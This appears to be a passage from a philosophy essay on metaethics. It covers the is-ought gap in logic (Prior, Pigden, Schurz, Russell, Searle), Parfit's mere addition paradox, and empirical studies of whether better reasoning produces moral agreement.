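On Street's view, Caligula has a reason to torture people because of what he values. But on Gibbard's view, when Tomas asks what Caligula has reason to do, he is asking what to do if he were Caligula, with all of Caligula's desires. Tomas can plan not to torture anyone even in that case, so he can say that Caligula has no reason to do it. Similarly, he can plan to avoid agony on Tuesdays in the case of being Parfit's man, and so judge the man's choice irrational. Humeans can therefore say most of what realists want to say about such people without claiming to have found a fact that those people missed. But Caligula can make plans too, and he will say that Tomas ought to torture people.

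People often fail to do what they judge they ought to do, which is one difficulty for Gibbard's view. A man who thinks he ought to get out of bed may stay there for another hour. Gibbard can say that part of him plans to get up, but that part is not in control. This is believable in his case, but a bitter or exhausted person might sincerely judge that he ought to help his neighbour and have no plan to do it.

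Clara's worry that her own plan may be mistaken is also harder to explain. An ordinary person might suspect that she has overlooked something and would plan differently if she were calmer or knew more, and she can plan to defer to that better judgement. But Clara is an ideal reasoner and has overlooked nothing. If she still wonders whether she is wrong about the heavy man, a realist will say that she is wondering about a fact, while Gibbard would have to say that she has not quite finished deciding.

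## What logic can and cannot derive about duties

Hume's view that reason does not choose our ends rests on his theory of what moves people to act. His remark about moral arguments in the *Treatise* does not depend on this theory, and many of his opponents accept it. He complained that writers on morality begin by saying what is and is not the case about God or human affairs, then suddenly switch to "ought". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he thought they should explain how it could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it."

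Philosophers usually read this as the claim that no valid argument has only non-moral premises and a moral conclusion. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, gives the example of someone who argues from "God commands me to do this" to "I ought to do this". The argument becomes valid if we add that people ought to do what God commands, but that is a moral principle. Clara's argument for pushing the heavy man likewise needs her principle that it is permissible to do whatever saves the most lives.

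This claim concerns only logic, which ignores the meanings of words like "bachelor". Pigden points out in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that "Fritz has no wife" therefore does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logic alone, though anyone who knows the word can draw the conclusion. Definitions might connect facts with duties in a similar way, and Hume himself defined virtue as whatever a suitable spectator would approve of.

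### Tea-drinking in England

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, defended Hume's claim in 1949 and then attacked it in *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960). His best-known example begins with this argument:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either it is common there or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, because an "either-or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. If its conclusion is moral, Hume was wrong. Suppose that we save his claim by denying that the conclusion is moral. Prior could then use the same statement as a premise:

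1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either it is common there or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
3. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is valid too, and its conclusion is certainly moral. So whether or not we count the either-or statement as moral, one of the two arguments has a moral conclusion and no moral premises. The choice of example doesn't matter because, as Humberstone explains in *A Farewell to Fragility*, Prior needs only a moral statement and a non-moral statement whose denial is also non-moral.

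Nobody could use these arguments to establish a duty to shoot anyone. Their first premises contradict each other, so the two arguments cannot both be sound. In 1988 the philosopher Toomas Karmo used this point to reply to Prior. He argued that where tea-drinking is common, the either-or statement is not moral, because it is true whatever people ought to do. Where tea-drinking is rare, the statement is moral, because its truth depends on what people ought to do. On this view, Prior found valid arguments from facts to duties but no sound ones. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether a statement like this is moral without first finding out whether tea-drinking is common in England.

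### Hedgehogs

Pigden's own reply begins with the argument that tea-drinking is common in England, so either it is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. This argument is as valid as Prior's first one, but we learn nothing about hedgehogs from it. Pigden calls an expression in the conclusion of a valid argument vacuous if replacing it there with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. The "ought" in Prior's first conclusion is vacuous in this sense.

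Pigden proved that a predicate can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it also occurs in the premises. If "ought" occurs only in the conclusion, we can replace it with "is a hedgehog", or any other predicate, without affecting whether the premises are true. If the argument is valid, no such replacement can make the conclusion false while the premises are true. In Prior's second argument, "ought" occurs non-vacuously in the conclusion, but it also occurs in a premise.

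If this is the right explanation, the gap between "is" and "ought" is no evidence that moral judgements merely express feelings or commands. Logic also cannot derive substantive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that do not mention them, yet claims about hedgehogs are factual. The gap also does not show that moral knowledge is impossible, since people might have moral knowledge that they did not infer from facts. Finnis and his colleagues think we know the basic goods in this way.

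Pigden's theorem covers first-order logic, the logic of words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". It allows us to replace only non-logical words. Many logicians think that "ought" is also a logical word, with its own rules. If they are right, the theorem does not apply to "ought".

### Obligation as truth in the best worlds

Deontic logic is the attempt to state these rules. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, uses a simple version. It begins with a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and picks out some of them as the best. In symbols, where O means "it is obligatory that", P means "it is permissible that" and S is the set of best worlds:

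Oφ is true if and only if φ is true in every world in S.

Pφ is true if and only if φ is true in at least one world in S.

Suppose there are only two possible worlds. In one, a bystander pushes the heavy man and the five people live. In the other, nobody pushes him and the five die. If only the second world is in S, pushing is wrong, as Tomas believes. If both are in S, the bystander may push or not, and if only the first is, the bystander must push. The definitions work equally well in all three cases, so we can use them to derive what is obligatory only after we have said which worlds are best. Other versions rank all the worlds from best to worst, so that they also cover what people should do after doing something wrong, but we still have to supply the ranking.

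Once we have chosen S, many things follow. If Jones ought to visit his neighbours, and it ought to be that he phones them if he visits, then he ought to phone them. But some of the results are strange. "It is raining or it is not raining" is true in every world, so it is obligatory. Gratzl and Pavlović (2023), in *Is, Ought, and Cut*, discuss a worse case, in which Smith is going to kill his mother:

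1. Smith ought not to kill his mother.
2. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently.
3. He does kill her.
4. So he ought to kill her gently.
5. In every world in which he kills her gently, he kills her. So he ought to kill her.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. Some logicians reject the last step because they deny that we ought to bring about everything that follows from what we ought to do. But we often rely on such steps, as when we infer that a doctor who ought to treat both of her patients ought to treat the first.

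Standard deontic logic also excludes conflicting duties, because no world contains both an act and its omission. If Clara promises her brother that she will attend a meeting and promises her sister that she will stay away, the standard system implies that she cannot be obliged to do both. Weaker systems allow her to have both duties. To choose between the systems, we need to decide whether duties can conflict, which looks like a moral question. Pigden makes a similar point about the principle that "ought" implies "can". Martin Luther thought that God's law requires things that people are unable to do. He may have been wrong, but Pigden finds it absurd to suppose that logic alone could refute him. This seems right, and it means that logicians who build such principles into deontic logic have already taken a position on a moral question.

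### Schurz's theorem and its exceptions

Despite these puzzles, the gap between facts and duties remains in many deontic logics. Gratzl and Pavlović examine four, from the standard system to a much weaker one that avoids the result about Smith. In each, consistent premises that contain no O never entail a purely normative conclusion, unless that conclusion is already true by logic. But Prior's either-or statement is partly factual, so this finding does not cover it.

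In *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), Gerhard Schurz proved that if purely factual premises entail a conclusion containing "ought", we can replace whatever comes after the "ought" with anything else and the conclusion will still follow. For example, if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and this still follows if we replace "shot" with "pampered". Pigden's result lets us replace the word "ought" itself, whereas Schurz's keeps it and lets us replace the duty. In both cases, the facts do not favour shooting New Zealanders over pampering them.

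Schurz's theorem holds only in logics without bridge principles, the premises that link facts to duties. One such principle is "ought implies can", by which Clara has no duty to lift the tram off the track if she cannot lift it. This inference becomes invalid if we replace "lift the tram" with "stand still" in the conclusion alone. Schurz found that the theorem is only slightly weakened if we add just this principle and the principle that whatever is necessary is obligatory. As Pigden explains, whenever factual premises then entail that something ought to be the case under certain conditions, they also entail that it *is* the case under those conditions, so the conclusion is useless as advice to the people involved.

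Stronger bridge principles would let Clara derive far more. If it were a truth of logic that people ought to do whatever saves the most lives, she could derive a duty to push from the speed of the tram and the size of the man. The premise about goodness that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added to Gewirth's proof is also a bridge principle. Anyone can deny such principles without contradicting the facts, though Schurz's theorem does not show that they are false.

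### Russell's barrier

Schurz has to say in advance which symbols are normative, and people who claim to have derived an "ought" from an "is" often dispute that classification. Russell avoids this difficulty by asking whether changing only S, the set of best worlds, could turn a statement from true to false. If it could, the statement is normative, and otherwise it is descriptive. "It ought to be raining or not raining" is descriptive, because it is true whichever worlds are best. Prior's either-or statement is normative, because if tea-drinking were rare, its truth would depend on S.

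Russell proved that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion *unless*, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion stays true however we change S. We can see why by applying her method to the bridge:

1. Take all the facts about the tram and the six people as premises. They leave two possibilities open, that a bystander pushes the man and that nobody does.
2. Suppose that a bystander ought to push, because a bystander pushes in all the best worlds.
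3. Now change S so that it contains only worlds in which nobody pushes. The facts about the tram are the same, so the premises are still true.
4. It is no longer true that a bystander ought to push. So the premises do not entail it.

If we change Tomas's best worlds to worlds in which a bystander pushes, the same reasoning shows that the facts do not entail that pushing is wrong.

The "unless" clause covers both Prior's first argument and "ought implies can". If tea-drinking is common, the either-or statement is true whatever we put in S. If Clara does not lift the tram in any possible world, she has no duty to lift it, whichever worlds we count as best. So the facts can entail some normative statements, but only ones that are true on every moral standard compatible with the facts, and Clara and Tomas would already agree about those.

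In 2010 Russell and Greg Restall published an earlier theorem without this clause. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that "A is necessary" is descriptive but entails "A is obligatory". This entailment is another exception under the newer theorem.

Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) applies the same method to several other limits on inference. For example, premises about particular people do not entail a conclusion about everyone. Pigden (2025), in a review of the book, illustrates this with the Cambridge spies. The claim that all the spies fled to Russia is true if we consider only Burgess and Maclean, but false if we add Blunt, who stayed in Britain. Similarly, premises about the past do not entail conclusions about the future. Nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about the future, so Pigden thinks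 we should not conclude from Hume's gap that there are no moral facts.

Humberstone, who also reviewed the book, doubts that Russell has answered Prior's original question. Prior asked whether we can sort individual statements into moral and non-moral ones so that the non-moral ones never entail the moral ones. Russell's theorem depends on whether the premises are descriptive when taken together, and it allows exceptions. Humberstone thinks Prior was right that individual statements can't be sorted this way.

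He also worries that the "unless" clause allows too many exceptions. A similar method could "prove" that, with exceptions, a statement about everything never entails a statement about something. Yet in standard logic "everything is physical" entails "something is physical", and this would just count as one of the exceptions. So having a theorem of this form is not much evidence that a barrier is important. The objection is weaker against the argument about the bridge, because there we can change S and see the conclusion become false.

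### Can a promise create an "ought"?

None of these theorems excludes a derivation that relies on what words mean. The American philosopher John Searle offered one in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964). In outline, it runs like this:

1. Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
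4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle added further conditions, such as that Jones was not acting in a play and that nothing had since cancelled the debt, but he did not think any of these were moral premises. In his view, promising is an institution, like football, whose rules create the facts within it. Saying certain words counts as taking on an obligation only because of the rules of promising, just as kicking a ball between two posts counts as scoring a goal only because of the rules of football.

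By Russell's test, the first statement does not entail the last, since we could choose best worlds in which Jones says the words and keeps his money. But Searle can answer that this ignores the meaning of "promise", just as imagining a bachelor with a wife ignores the meaning of "bachelor".

R. M. Hare replied in *The Promising Game* (1964) that the rule creating the obligation is not merely a rule about words, because nobody can accept it without accepting a moral principle about keeping promises. His reply is easier to assess when we consider an institution we no longer accept. Suppose an old code of honour obliges any man who says "I accept your challenge" to fight a duel, and Tomas says the words. A historian can report that Tomas has accepted a challenge and that the code obliges him to fight, but still think he ought to stay at home.

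The word "obligation" in Searle's fourth step has the same ambiguity. If it means only that the rules of promising require Jones to pay, the step states a fact about an institution and follows from the earlier steps. But then the fifth step means only that Jones ought to pay according to those rules. If the fifth step means that he really ought to pay, Searle needs the further premise that people ought to do what the rules of promising require. That premise is a very plausible bridge principle, but it is a moral claim.

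Searle might say that Jones, unlike the historian, used the institution himself and cannot now disown its rules. But Tomas used the code of honour too. If we think that Jones must pay but Tomas need not fight, we think so because we have a better opinion of promising than of duelling, and nothing in the form of the two arguments supports that preference.

### Three populations and a contradiction

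Logic can still show people that they have to change their minds. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, from *Reasons and Persons*, is a good example. Suppose that we can measure how well someone's life goes, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Now compare three possible populations:

| Population | Welfare | Total | Average | Best-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
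| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| A+ | 10 people at 10 and 10 more at 4 | 140 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 20 people at 8 | 160 | 8 | 8 |

The extra people in A+ live on a distant island and have no effect on the first ten. Many people find all three of these judgements plausible:

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living.
2. B is better than A+, because its people have more welfare in total and share it equally.
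3. A is better than B, because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

If "better than" is transitive, these three judgements cannot all be true. B is better than A+, which is at least as good as A, so B must be better than A, which contradicts the third judgement, that A is better than B. The contradiction remains even if we weaken the first judgement to say only that A+ is not worse than A, perhaps because the two are too different to rank. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the weakened judgement.

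An ideal reasoner must therefore give something up, but the contradiction does not determine what. Suppose Clara ranks populations by their total welfare. She puts B first and A last, and rejects the third judgement. Tomas ranks them by average welfare, so he puts A first and A+ last, and rejects the first. Someone who cared only about the welfare of the best-off person would reject the second, because the best-off person in B is worse off than the best-off person in A+. All three rankings are consistent. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, keep judgements like these and question whether "better than" is transitive.

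Logic also helps people find out what else their principles imply. By Clara's ranking, doubling the population and cutting everyone's welfare by a fifth, as in the change from A to B, is always an improvement because the total rises. After ten such changes there are 10,240 people with a welfare of about 1.07 each, and Clara must say that this is better than ten people at 10. Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant. Tomas has a difficulty too. If ten people are in agony, with a welfare of −10, adding another ten at −9 raises the average, so he must call it an improvement. Clara and Tomas can each work out what the other's principle implies, but they still have to judge which implication is harder to believe.

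## Does better reasoning bring moral agreement? The evidence

Researchers can't test whether Clara and Tomas would ever agree, because ideal reasoners don't exist. They can only study people who are somewhat closer to the ideal than others. They can check whether philosophers, who spend years on moral arguments, agree with one another. They can also test how reflection and argument affect people's judgements, or study what ended old moral disputes.

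Even if better reasoners clearly tended to agree more about moral questions, perfect reasoners might still disagree about some of them, just as training makes runners faster but perfect training would not make them all equally fast.

### What philosophers believe

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey from October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards the main answers. Respondents could choose more than one, and many gave some other reply.

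| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Should one divert a tram so that it kills one person instead of five? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should one push a man off a bridge to save five? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
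| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes 18%, no 75% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what makes a good character. Most respondents thought there are objective moral truths, but fewer than two-fifths supported any single theory of what those truths are. They agreed more about some particular questions. Three-quarters opposed capital punishment, and more than twice as many shared Tomas's view of the push as shared Clara's.

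Some of these philosophers had also answered a similar survey in 2009. Among this group, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points, which Bourget and Chalmers take to confirm that philosophers seldom change their minds. But these are net changes, so if ten people gave up consequentialism for deontology and ten others did the reverse, the totals would stay the same.

The philosopher Brian Leiter thinks such disagreement is the clearest challenge to moral realism, because philosophers have had more time and training than anyone else to correct their mistakes. Parfit would have replied that secular ethics is still young. The survey can't show which of them is right, since philosophers might disagree because they reason imperfectly or because perfect reasoning permits more than one answer. Its majorities are also hard to interpret, because four-fifths of the respondents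 belonged to the analytic tradition, and people trained in similar departments may share opinions for that reason alone.

### The order of the cases

An ideal reasoner would judge the push the same way whichever case came before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether philosophers meet this standard. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was to divert the boxcar towards a single person. The other was either to push a hiker in front of it or to drop someone there through a trapdoor.

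Participants gave the diversion an average rating of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. Of those who read the diversion first, 24% gave it and the push the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read the push first. Apparently, many people who had just condemned the push became stricter about the diversion. Order affected philosophers as much as everyone else. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated their two cases alike when the diversion came first and 56% when it came second, although this comparison included only 99 specialists.

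Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. They were less likely to rate the two cases alike, so the instructions seem to have had some effect. But the order of the cases influenced them just as much as it influenced the other participants.

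Wording also affected philosophers' choices. In one case, a disease threatened 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In cases like this, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would "be saved", but 79% chose it when the same options were described by how many would "die". Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect were no less influenced by the wording.

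The evidence about general principles is weaker. In an earlier study, from 2012, the order of the cases affected how many philosophers then agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect (62% in one order, 46% in the other). The later study did not find this difference.

Ninety-eight seconds is also very little time to think about a moral problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on these cases, would change her verdicts with the order. Still, their results weaken Leiter's argument, because they make it more likely that some disagreement among philosophers comes from ordinary mistakes. But order cannot explain all the disagreement, since participants who read the cases in the same order also disagreed. Philosophers might therefore still disagree even if they stopped making such mistakes.

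### A class on eating meat

Philosophers may be unusually set in their opinions. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned some to a session on the ethics of eating meat and the others to one on giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a fifty-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

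The researchers also checked students' campus meal card purchases. In the meat group, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign that the meat group's share rose again during the two months of records. Purchase records are better evidence than a questionnaire, since students can easily tell a teacher what the teacher wants to hear.

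It is less clear what changed their minds. The students may have followed the argument, but they may also have trusted their teachers, copied their classmates or felt disgust at the video. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a follow-up study with 730 students, who all read James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism and discussed it. Half also watched footage from factory farms. This design can show what the footage added, but not what the argument did by itself, because every student read the argument.

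An argument can also change people's minds without bringing them closer to agreement. The meat group, at 43%, was more evenly divided about factory farming than the charity group, at 29%. To find out whether argument produces agreement, researchers would have to give people the best arguments on both sides and follow them for years. Even then, they would learn only how students respond, and Clara and Tomas might respond differently.

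### Insults, honour and an innocent man

In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for actual moral disagreements that do not seem to come from ignorance, self-interest or irrationality, and argued that these would probably survive even if everyone reasoned well. Brandt had done something similar with the Hopi children's treatment of birds.

Their main example is research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on white Americans, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an imaginary job applicant. In some letters, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In others, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Of the employers who replied, those in the South were more sympathetic to the killer than those in the North, but the two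 groups treated the thief alike. In surveys, white southerners were also more likely to call violence "extremely justified" after an insult.

Nisbett and Cohen trace this to the herders who settled much of the South. Thieves can drive animals away, so where the law is weak, a herder benefits from a reputation for retaliating. They think the code of honour persisted after herding declined.

Doris and his colleagues argue that none of the usual explanations fits. Northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult, and there is no evidence that either group is worse at reasoning. The employers weren't defending their own honour, so they don't seem to have been making an exception for themselves.

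A second example is more like the bridge case. Researchers told Chinese and American students about a town where people will riot and kill many others unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. The authorities do not know who did it, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for what happened to him. Both groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer.

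There are several possible explanations for these differences besides moral disagreement. A southern employer might forgive the killer without thinking that he was entitled to fight. This objection is fair for the letters but weaker for the surveys, which asked about justification directly. Southerners might also believe that a man who ignores one insult will suffer worse ones. If so, the dispute would be partly about facts, even though both groups recognise the same insults. Doris and his colleagues answer that some southerners might keep the code whatever it cost, as the motto "death before dishonor" suggests.

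*Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that answers about the framed man reveal defects, such as partiality, that ideal agents would not have. This explanation of disagreement, like Aquinas's and Firth's, needs evidence of the defects other than the answers themselves.

Fitzpatrick (2014) gives the most plausible reply in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*. He points out that most moral judgements are quick intuitions that people form without conscious reasoning, based on norms they absorbed while growing up. Neither the employers nor the students had spent much time comparing those intuitions with rival principles, so their disagreement tells us little about what they would think if they had. Fitzpatrick claims only that Doris and his colleagues have more work to do, not that reflection would bring the two sides together. Freivogel's simulations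 of reflective equilibrium suggest that it might not.

Some differences concern the principles that divide Clara and Tomas. Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge harmful acts worse than equally harmful failures to act, while Mayan people in a nearby town did. Tomas needs a distinction like this because he condemns killing one person more than letting five die. People who share a language and a history can evidently differ about it. But the study compared people's intuitions, not their conclusions after long reflection, so Fitzpatrick's reply applies here too.

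### The decline of support for slavery

Philosophers who expect reasoning to produce agreement often give slavery as their example. Aristotle defended it and European empires grew rich on it, but hardly anyone defends it today. Michael Smith had such cases in mind when he treated past agreement as evidence of discoverable moral truths. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, objects that past agreement has other possible explanations that do not require moral facts. Realists would need historical evidence that these explanations are wrong.

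Agreement that slavery is wrong has several possible explanations besides better reasoning. One is that slavery was ended by force. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolution, and the American South gave up slavery after losing a war, so later generations grew up without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), J. L. Mackie thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. People today might likewise condemn slavery because they have never lived with it. Economic interest is another explanation, since free workers had reason to fear competition from unpaid labour.

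These explanations account for much of the change in law, but they explain the first abolitionists less well. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery, although it was legal and some of their fellow Quakers owned slaves. They appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they want to be treated. Later, former slaves such as Frederick Douglass published accounts of their lives, which made it harder to believe that enslaved people were content. So moral argument and factual evidence probably changed some minds, even if wars and laws changed more.

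This history is still not much evidence about ideal reasoners. The Germantown protest could persuade only readers who already cared about treating like cases alike. Slave owners had a financial reason to ignore it, and enslaved people did not need persuading. The history suggests that people with similar basic concerns tend to agree once they know the facts and stop favouring themselves. Clara and Tomas already know the facts and neither gains from the push, so the kind of progress that ended support for slavery would not resolve their disagreement. Sobel also points out that past agreement often had causes other than good reasoning, which makes the history even less useful as evidence.

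Choosing only disputes that ended may also be misleading. Three hundred years ago, few Europeans doubted that eating meat was morally permissible, and now philosophers are almost evenly split about it. If reasoning caused that change, it reduced agreement. Smith could reply that opinion about slavery was also divided for a long time before it settled. But nobody can tell during a dispute whether it will end the same way.

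### Does moral truth require agreement?

Even if Clara and Tomas would never agree, however long they talked, a moral realist can still say that one of them is right. McGrath argues in *Moral Realism without Convergence* that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence. If "ideal conditions" include whatever it takes to reach the moral truth, everyone in those conditions will agree by definition. If they include only good logic and the non-moral facts, realism does not imply that these are enough to produce agreement. Similarly, two historians could reason perfectly from the same surviving letters and still disagree about why a king changed his will, even though he had some reason.

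Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, examines several versions of the argument from disagreement and finds none decisive. He and McGrath seem right that disagreement alone cannot refute realism. But realists usually want moral truths that people can discover, and Russ Shafer-Landau says that without such access, realism would have "about zero appeal". A realist who gives up on convergence must therefore explain how someone like Tomas could know the push is wrong when Clara, who has all the same information, does not.

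Realists can also concede that some moral questions have no definite answer. The push may be one of them, as Smith now allows. Don Loeb and others doubt that this helps much, because competent people would presumably notice when a question had no definite answer and stop holding firm opinions about it. Clara and Tomas still have firm opinions even though they notice everything.

Giving up on convergence also makes it harder to show that Clara and Tomas mean the same thing by "permissible", unlike Streumer's two speakers. *Normative realism* asks whether realists can explain how people whose views would never converge could use a word like this to refer to the same property.

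### Disagreement and moral knowledge

There could be a truth about the push that nobody knows. McGrath argued in 2008 that people do not know something if another person denies it and they have no more reason to suspect that person of a mistake than themselves. This extends Sidgwick's fourth test from certainty to knowledge. Neither Clara nor Tomas passes this test, so neither would know whether a bystander may push the man, even if one of them were right.

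McGrath applied her argument to controversial questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. She did not think it threatened every moral belief, because she did not consider people with very unusual opinions equally reliable judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that specialists may be less divided about some of these questions than McGrath assumed. The 2020 survey supports this for capital punishment, which three-quarters of respondents opposed, but not for eating meat. But philosophers read one another's work, and a majority is good evidence only if its members reached their opinions fairly independently.

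Critics of McGrath's principle say that people may sometimes keep a belief even when an equally good judge rejects it. They also point out that philosophers disagree about the principle itself, so by its own standard nobody knows it is true. In the survey, 70% of those who answered the question thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If that is correct, Clara and Tomas may both be rational. It would still be odd for Tomas to claim that he *knows* the push is wrong while admitting that Clara's opposite belief is just as reasonable.

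William Tolhurst's argument from 1987 requires no actual disagreement at all. In outline, it goes like this:

1. If someone's moral belief is justified, there could not be another person who matches them in every relevant respect and believes the opposite.
2. For any moral belief, there could be such a person, with the same non-moral beliefs and equal skill in reasoning.
3. So no moral belief is justified, at least if moral beliefs are about the kind of facts that realists describe.

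Anyone who thinks that the same evidence can justify opposite beliefs will reject the first step. The second step assumes that only non-moral beliefs and skill in reasoning are relevant. Tolhurst saw that a realist could deny this by claiming that some people have a special ability to recognise moral truths, though he thought the realist would then have to explain what this ability is.

Surveys and experiments cannot settle the second step, because it concerns every possible reasoner. Nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad, but this does not show that every perfect reasoner must agree. And if two people disagreed, that would not show that both had every relevant ability. Tomas could say that he has the special ability and Clara lacks it, but she could say the same about him, and they would need a test for it that did not depend on who was right about the push.
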